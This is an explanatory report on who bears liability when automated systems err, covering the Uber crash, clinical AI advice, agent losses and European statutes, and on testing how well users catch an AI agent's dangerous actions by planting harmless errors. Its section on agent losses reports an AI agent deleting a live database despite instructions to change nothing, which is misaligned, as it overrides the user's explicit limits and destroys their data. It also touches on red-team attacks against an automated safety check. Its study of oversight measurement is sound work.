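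The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also found many failings at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. It had removed the second employee from the car some months earlier. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture for Uber's failure to deal with complacency among its operators.

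Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of a system they had little control over. Elish's examples came from aviation and nuclear power, where early accounts of accidents focused on the operators and overlooked the design that had confused them.

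The phrase fits the outcome in Tempe better than it fits the facts. Vasquez had a working brake pedal, had been trained for the job and was breaking a company rule about phones. An operator watching the road would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. It would be odd to excuse her because Uber was also at fault, and removing all personal blame would give operators less reason to pay attention. The unfairness lies more in prosecuting only one of several parties than in blaming her.

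The threat of blame may keep a driver off her phone, but it can't make her notice a rare error after two hours of uneventful driving. A paying user who watches conscientiously and still reacts too late is much closer to Elish's description than Vasquez was. The *Benavides* jury held both the driver and the company responsible, which civil courts can do more easily than criminal ones.

### Clinicians who follow or override AI advice

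A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States must usually show that the clinician gave worse care than a competent colleague in the same specialty would have given, and that this caused harm. A computer's advice doesn't set that standard, so the clinician's liability depends more on whether she gave ordinary good care than on whether she agreed with the software.

| | She follows the advice | She overrides it |
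| --- | --- | --- |
| The software recommends standard care | Usually protected, even if the patient is harmed | Exposed if the patient is harmed |
| The software recommends something unusual | Exposed if the patient is harmed | Usually protected, even if the advice was right |

This gives clinicians a reason to ignore software when it offers something new. That reason will weaken as AI becomes part of ordinary practice, because failing to consult it may then count as poor care.

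Jurors may not apply the rule as lawyers describe it. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had harmed a patient. Participants were more lenient if the physician had accepted a recommendation for standard care than if she had rejected it. They showed no similar leniency when the physician had rejected unusual advice and given standard care. The software also leaves a record, so if a radiologist dismisses a flag on what turns out to be a tumour, the patient's lawyer can use that record as evidence.

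If a clinician was misled by plausible but wrong advice, the patient may have trouble holding anyone liable. Physicians in the experiments described earlier often missed such errors, so a defence lawyer could argue that a competent colleague would have missed this one too and that the clinician was therefore not negligent. The vendor will reply that its product only gave advice and that the clinician made the decision. Both arguments could succeed, leaving the patient to bear the loss. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of clinicians it employs. It may also be liable itself if it bought the software without checking it, but the patient would have to prove that it failed to do so.

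### A deleted database and an unwanted purchase

Makers of AI agents leave most losses with the user. In their 2025 versions, the consumer terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic offered the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months (OpenAI) or six months (Anthropic). If a developer paid Anthropic $100 a month and its agent deleted a database that cost $50,000 to rebuild, she could recover at most $600 under those terms, and only if she could show that the company was liable. A court might refuse to enforce the cap in an extreme case, such as gross negligence, and consumer law in some countries overrides it.

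So far, companies have dealt with such losses through goodwill. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered a refund and added safeguards, and Lemkin recovered the data. A customer with a smaller audience might have got less attention.

Unwanted purchases usually cost the user less, but her legal position is no better. Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the deal, so a shop can hold the user to an order her agent placed. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges, but her bank may argue that she authorised the agent when she connected the card. Her best remedy is often the shop's returns policy or, in the EU, the right to cancel most online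 purchases within 14 days. A purchase she approved herself in a prompt is even harder to dispute.

No reported court decision appears to settle who pays when a customer's own agent makes such a mistake. In the nearest well-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, if software is never responsible for itself, a shop or a stranger harmed by an agent's mistake will seek compensation from the person who deployed it.

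### Three statutes in Europe

Recent laws in the EU and the UK allocate responsibility in different ways.

| Law | What it does | When it applies | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Requires organisations that use high-risk AI to give oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products | Private users, most coding agents and, for the most part, cars |
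| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes producers, including software makers, pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Business data and purely financial losses |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised self-driving car drives | The government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 | Drivers of systems that need supervision |

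The AI Act comes closest to requiring the selection and training of overseers, and it calls for high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them. The duty to select and train overseers falls on employers and other organisations. Someone who lets an agent manage her own email is not a "deployer" under the Act, so nobody has to check that she is competent.

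The Product Liability Directive will matter more to ordinary users. It treats software as a product, and a court deciding whether a product is defective may consider foreseeable behaviour by users, including lapses of concentration. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, and a company can't exclude its liability by contract. If an agent wipes a family's photographs because of a defect, the family can claim the cost of restoring them. The developer with the $50,000 database can't claim under the directive, which excludes data used for professional purposes.

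The directive also differs from Florida law in how it treats bystanders. If a defect and a careless driver together injure a pedestrian, she can claim all her compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the driver. Only her own fault reduces the amount she receives. Under this rule, Tesla would initially owe the whole $129 million in *Benavides*, though European courts award far smaller sums.

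Under the British Act, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human watching it. While such a car is driving itself, the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for traffic offences. The insurer compensates victims first and can then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer. The person in the driving seat must still take over when the car gives her proper notice. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has no such authorisation, so the Act doesn't protect its drivers, who keep their ordinary duties.

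### Whether screening and training add to liability

A company's lawyers may object to measuring how well users catch errors, because a bad result proves that the company knew users would miss them. Their worry has a basis in *Benavides*, where Tesla's own strikeout records became evidence that it had watched McGee misuse Autopilot and let him continue. Knowledge also matters for punitive damages, which in Florida require intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

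Not knowing that users would miss errors is a poor defence for a company. Courts in design and negligence cases generally ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and published experiments already show that users miss many errors. A lack of training can also count against a company. In a case against Tesla, the judge listed it among the evidence that Autopilot was unreasonably dangerous, and one of the victims' experts noted that other carmakers had announced training for their dealers by 2017.

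The share of errors that users catch can change which precautions count as reasonable. Suppose an agent attempts 200 destructive actions a year across all its customers, each costing $20,000 if nobody stops it, and an undo feature would prevent nearly all the losses for $1 million a year. If users catch 90% of the errors, 20 get through and cost $400,000, so the company can defend leaving the feature out. If they catch 14%, about the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, 172 get through and cost $3.4 million, and the omission is much harder to defend. A company that had assumed 90% would also have to explain why it never checked.

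Screening can also expose a company to liability. If it tests applicants and admits those who fail, it has a record of knowingly giving a dangerous product to people unfit to supervise it. A company that advertises its screening may also have to carry it out with reasonable care. Training helps the company show that a user understood her duty, which may raise her share of the blame, but it doesn't excuse the company for a defect that no training could overcome.

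Measurement probably reduces liability if the company acts on the results and increases it if the company ignores them. Under US evidence rules, a victim generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, but this protection doesn't cover a test result that the company had before the accident and ignored. Before it runs a test, the company should therefore decide which results would make it restrict the product, and afterward it should record what it did about each one.

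## Testing selected users with planted errors

Before widening access, a company needs to know whether the users it has screened and trained catch enough of the product's errors. It can test this by planting harmless errors among the product's real actions and counting how many the users stop.

### Fictitious weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to its scans of between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image.

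*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Overall, however, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images. Results on planted images were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but overstated the share of real threats they would catch.

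One likely reason is that some planted images are too obvious. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 of these images, and about a third looked unrealistic. The share was 8% for threats inside a bag and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put a bomb.

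An organisation that tests itself may also get results that are too favourable. In *Aviation Security*, Grover (2016) told the US Senate that an independent contractor's tests had cast doubt on the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) own covert tests, which had probably overstated its screeners' performance. A company should therefore have someone outside the product team choose the planted errors and count how many of them users catch.

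### How planting changes what people look for

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and planting extra ones can help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search screens full of the letter L for a T, which appeared on 10% of screens. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens with a T, and pointed out the T afterwards, the students found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms.

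The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In an experiment with two possible targets, detection of the frequently planted one rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the rarely planted one hardly changed. In another experiment, detection of a target they never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often. A company that plants only deletions may likewise teach its users to look for deletions and leave them no better at noticing an email to the wrong person.

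Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tested seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets helped, and they also increased false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more effective than having two people check each scan.

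If planting errors makes users more alert, it also complicates measurement, because their catch rate may fall when the planting stops. A company should plant errors rarely if it wants to measure ordinary vigilance, but more often if it wants to keep users alert, and in that case it should continue for as long as it relies on them.

### A procedure for a coding agent

The maker of a coding agent could run the test as follows.

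1. Build a large collection of errors from the incident log, covering every serious kind. Run the automated check on each one and note which it misses.
2. Occasionally replace the text of a permission prompt with a planted error, at a random point in the session. Neither answer runs anything. Afterwards, tell the user what happened and show her the real prompt.
3. Show the same errors to a comparison group of users whom the company has neither screened nor trained.
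4. Record every approval and refusal, including those for ordinary prompts, along with the length and pace of the session.
5. Hold back some errors for later tests.

The large collection follows the advice of Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, that planted threats should represent the items screeners must find. Pace matters too. In a four-month field study that Buser (2023) describes in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, screeners' hit rate fell over a session only when they were judging many images per minute.

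Testing people on errors held back from their practice shows whether an improvement extends beyond the examples they practised on. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated check in a similar way. Anthropic first strengthened the check against attacks Apollo had shared. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the check stopped about half of those it would previously have missed.

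Real errors can be very rare. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, whereas half of standard laboratory searches contain a target. A company with enough users can plant errors at a similarly low rate. If 300 users each see 50 prompts a day and one prompt in 1,000 is a planted error, the company collects 15 results a day, or 300 in 20 working days, an average of one per user.

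### Why a catch rate needs a false-alarm rate

Suppose that such a test produces these results, with a sample of 3,000 harmless prompts for comparison.

| | User refuses | User approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted error | 240 (caught) | 60 (missed) |
| Harmless action | 150 (false alarms) | 2,850 (correctly approved) |

The catch rate is 240 out of 300, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 150 out of 3,000, or 5%. If the users had refused 2,400 of the harmless actions instead of 150, their catch rate would still be 80%, but they would be refusing four in five prompts regardless of content.

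Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell errors from correct actions (her sensitivity) from the amount of evidence she needs before she refuses (her criterion). The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the users in the table, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. For users who refuse 80% of everything, it is zero. With a d′ of 2.5, a user could catch 95% of errors if she accepted a false-alarm rate of 20%, or 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. (Buser cautions that d′ assumes an equal spread of evidence for both kinds of case, which X-ray images seem to violate, so a company should always report the two rates as well.)

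*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. A user who catches 80% of errors in a test full of them could therefore catch 50% in daily work without having lost any skill, and more lessons on recognising errors might not help her.

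Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments that gave feedback after every answer. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was wrong. A company should therefore give feedback on planted errors and omit the routine confirmations.

Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but we can't tell why without their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts they refused. If that rate was 3%, their d′ (a measure of how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones) was about 0.8, which is poor. If it was only one in 5,000, their d′ was about 2.4, meaning they could tell the difference but were very reluctant to refuse.

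Buser and colleagues couldn't count false alarms, because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of them for breaches such as too much liquid. Users of an agent also refuse harmless prompts for good reasons, such as a change of plan, so the company should ask them why before counting a refusal as a false alarm.

### How many errors, and how many users

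Suppose a company wants to show that its group catches more than 90% of errors. If the true rate were 90%, the group would catch all 29 planted errors with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore shows a catch rate above 90% with 95% confidence.

If the group misses one error, the company needs 46 planted errors to show the same thing, and if the group misses two, it needs 61. The company has to set the number before the test, because extending it from 29 errors to 46 after one miss gives the group a second chance to pass. A group that truly catches 90% of errors would then have about a 7% chance of passing, up from 4.7%.

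Small tests also fail good groups. A group that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 in a test. A test with 180 errors that allows 11 misses would pass this group about four times in five, and is just as strict as the 29-error test with a group that catches 90%.

These calculations assume that the results are independent, so each error should go to a different user. Suppose that half of all users catch every error and the other half catch none, so the true catch rate is 50%. If the company shows ten errors to each of three users, there is a one in eight chance of a perfect score, 30 catches out of 30. If it shows one error to each of 30 users, that chance is about one in a billion.

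Real users differ less starkly, but the problem remains. If each user sees m errors, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same user, n results provide only as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent results. With ρ at 0.2, 300 results are equivalent to about 44 independent ones if they come from ten users, and about 214 if they come from 100. The test also needs a variety of errors. Catch rates differed so widely among the silent errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' study that a test with only one of them would mostly have measured how hard that error was to catch.

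Comparing selected with unselected users takes more people. If unselected users catch 40% of planted errors and selected users catch 55%, the company needs about 175 users in each group, each given one error, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Judging an individual takes far more planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of screeners' scores, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. By their formula, ten images would give a reliability of only about 0.16.

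Customers may differ from one another more than airport screeners do, since airports have already selected and trained their screeners. In the hypothetical pool used earlier for screening, where 30% of applicants catch 80% of errors and the rest catch 40%, a test with ten planted errors has a reliability of about 0.6. That is enough to reject many weak overseers but too little to rank the others. Very easy errors reduce reliability further because nearly everybody catches them. At the airport, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 as the hit rate rose above 90%.

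### What a user adds to an automated check

The published counts from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers allow a full breakdown.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check stopped 89.0% by itself. The testers refused six more, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6%. If they had caught 13.6% of the commands that the check allowed, the same share as they caught overall, they would have added about 16. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time.

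The shortfall probably arose because the commands that got past the check also looked harmless to the testers who read them. A routine-looking command that deletes the wrong folder, for example, could get past both. Inattention doesn't explain the shortfall, because a tester who approves prompts without reading them misses obvious and subtle commands equally often, so her misses would be unrelated to the check's.

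A small gain might not be worth having, because users also stop harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the check lets 110 of the harmful ones through. Users who perform like the testers would stop about six of those 110. If they also refused 3% of harmless actions, they would interrupt the agent about 30,000 times.

This result may not apply to experts working on their own projects, who have information that the check lacks, or to plans, which users reject far more often than commands. Anthropic's experiment did not test either case.

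A company can most efficiently measure what its own users add by planting errors that its check has already missed. Otherwise, a check as good as Anthropic's will catch nearly nine in ten of the planted errors, and the company will learn nothing from those about what users add.

### Consent to being tested

The company can't announce each planted error without spoiling the test, but it can ask for consent to the practice in advance. The airport's screeners, for example, knew that the system was monitoring them. The company should tell a customer roughly how often it plants errors, what it records, who sees her results, and whether she can lose access because of a bad result. Managers shouldn't see an employee's results if they are based on only one or two errors.

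A planted error can cause trouble even when no command runs. A user who sees a prompt to send her client list to a stranger may call her security team, so the company has to explain the test immediately afterward. Users may also come to assume that any alarming prompt is a test and approve it, so the company should tell them that refusing is right whether or not it is a test. It should plant silent errors only in a practice project, because a fault planted in real billing code could go live if somebody forgot to remove it.

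Carmakers have to plant errors in a simulator, or on a closed course with a safety driver who can brake, because a deliberate swerve on a public road would endanger the driver and other people. Hospitals can't put wrong advice into the record of a patient under treatment, but they can use simulated patients or old cases with known outcomes. Becker and colleagues suggest mixing scans with known cancers into a radiologist's workload. This would be safe if the planted scans stayed out of patients' records, though reading them would take time away from real patients.

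Drivers expect trouble in a simulator and can't get hurt, so their results need to be compared with real driving, just as airports compare results on planted images with results from covert tests. A carmaker could measure how quickly the same drivers correct similar errors on the road. If they react more slowly there, the simulator's catch rate overstates how many errors they would catch in real driving.

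### From results to a decision

Before seeing any results, the company should set its limits based on how much harm it can accept. If an agent attempts ten harmful actions in every 100,000 and the company can tolerate one getting through, the users and the automated check must together stop 90% of them. The company also needs a limit on false alarms, because users who are interrupted too often will switch the protection off.

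It should then decide separately for each kind of error. US airports do something similar with individual screeners. According to Grover, a screener who misses an item in a covert test must stop the particular duty in which she missed it until she has retrained.

| What the test shows | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| There are too few results to tell whether the group meets the limits | Leave access as it is and collect more |
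| The users and the check together meet both limits, and the users contribute substantially | Widen access in stages and keep planting errors; if unselected users do equally well, drop the screening |
| The group misses errors that its best members catch reliably | Retrain, then test again with errors held back for the purpose |
| Even the best users miss the error, and so does the check | Narrow the task: remove the permission, or disable the feature where the error occurs |
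| The check catches nearly everything that the users catch, and much more | Move the check to a machine, and ask users only about what they alone know, such as what they meant |
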